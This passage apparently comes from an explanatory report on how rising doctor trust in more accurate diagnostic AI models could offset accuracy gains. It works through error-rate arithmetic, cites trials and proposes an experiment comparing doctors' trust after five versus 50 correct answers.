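A more accurate model makes the hazard rarer, but doctors may then check its answers less carefully. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients and doctors follow 30% of its wrong answers, so that 30 patients in 1,000 get a wrong diagnosis from it. If a new model is wrong for only 5%, doctors would have to follow 60% of its wrong answers to cancel the improvement. If it is wrong for 2%, only 20 patients in 1,000 would get a wrong diagnosis even if doctors followed every wrong answer. Greater trust can therefore offset a small improvement in accuracy but not a very large one, unless the remaining errors are more harmful.

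Nobody seems to have measured whether doctors' trust rises that much. The two Pakistani trials can't show it, because they used different models and the trial with ChatGPT-5.1 had no group with error-free advice. The benefit of the traffic light suggests that doctors adjust their trust when they see accuracy figures, but the researchers only tested the benchmark score and the case ratings together.

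Older evidence suggests that doctors don't follow a model just because it is accurate. In the GPT-4 trial described earlier, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors who could use the model scored 76%, while the model alone scored 92%. Doctors may trust such models more now that they have had more time to get used to them.

The evidence on the models is more recent than the evidence on doctors. The newest models that Lopez and colleagues tested, such as Gemini 3 Pro, were much harder to mislead than GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the feedback they gave it was meant to be correct, so their results don't show how it responds to a doctor's wrong guess. Chen and colleagues also used a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, but only to score decisions.

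Researchers could measure the effect of trust by giving two groups of doctors the same wrong answer, one group after five correct answers and the other after 50. If the second group followed the wrong answer more often, hospitals could not assume that doctors would catch the same share of errors after an upgrade to a more accurate model.
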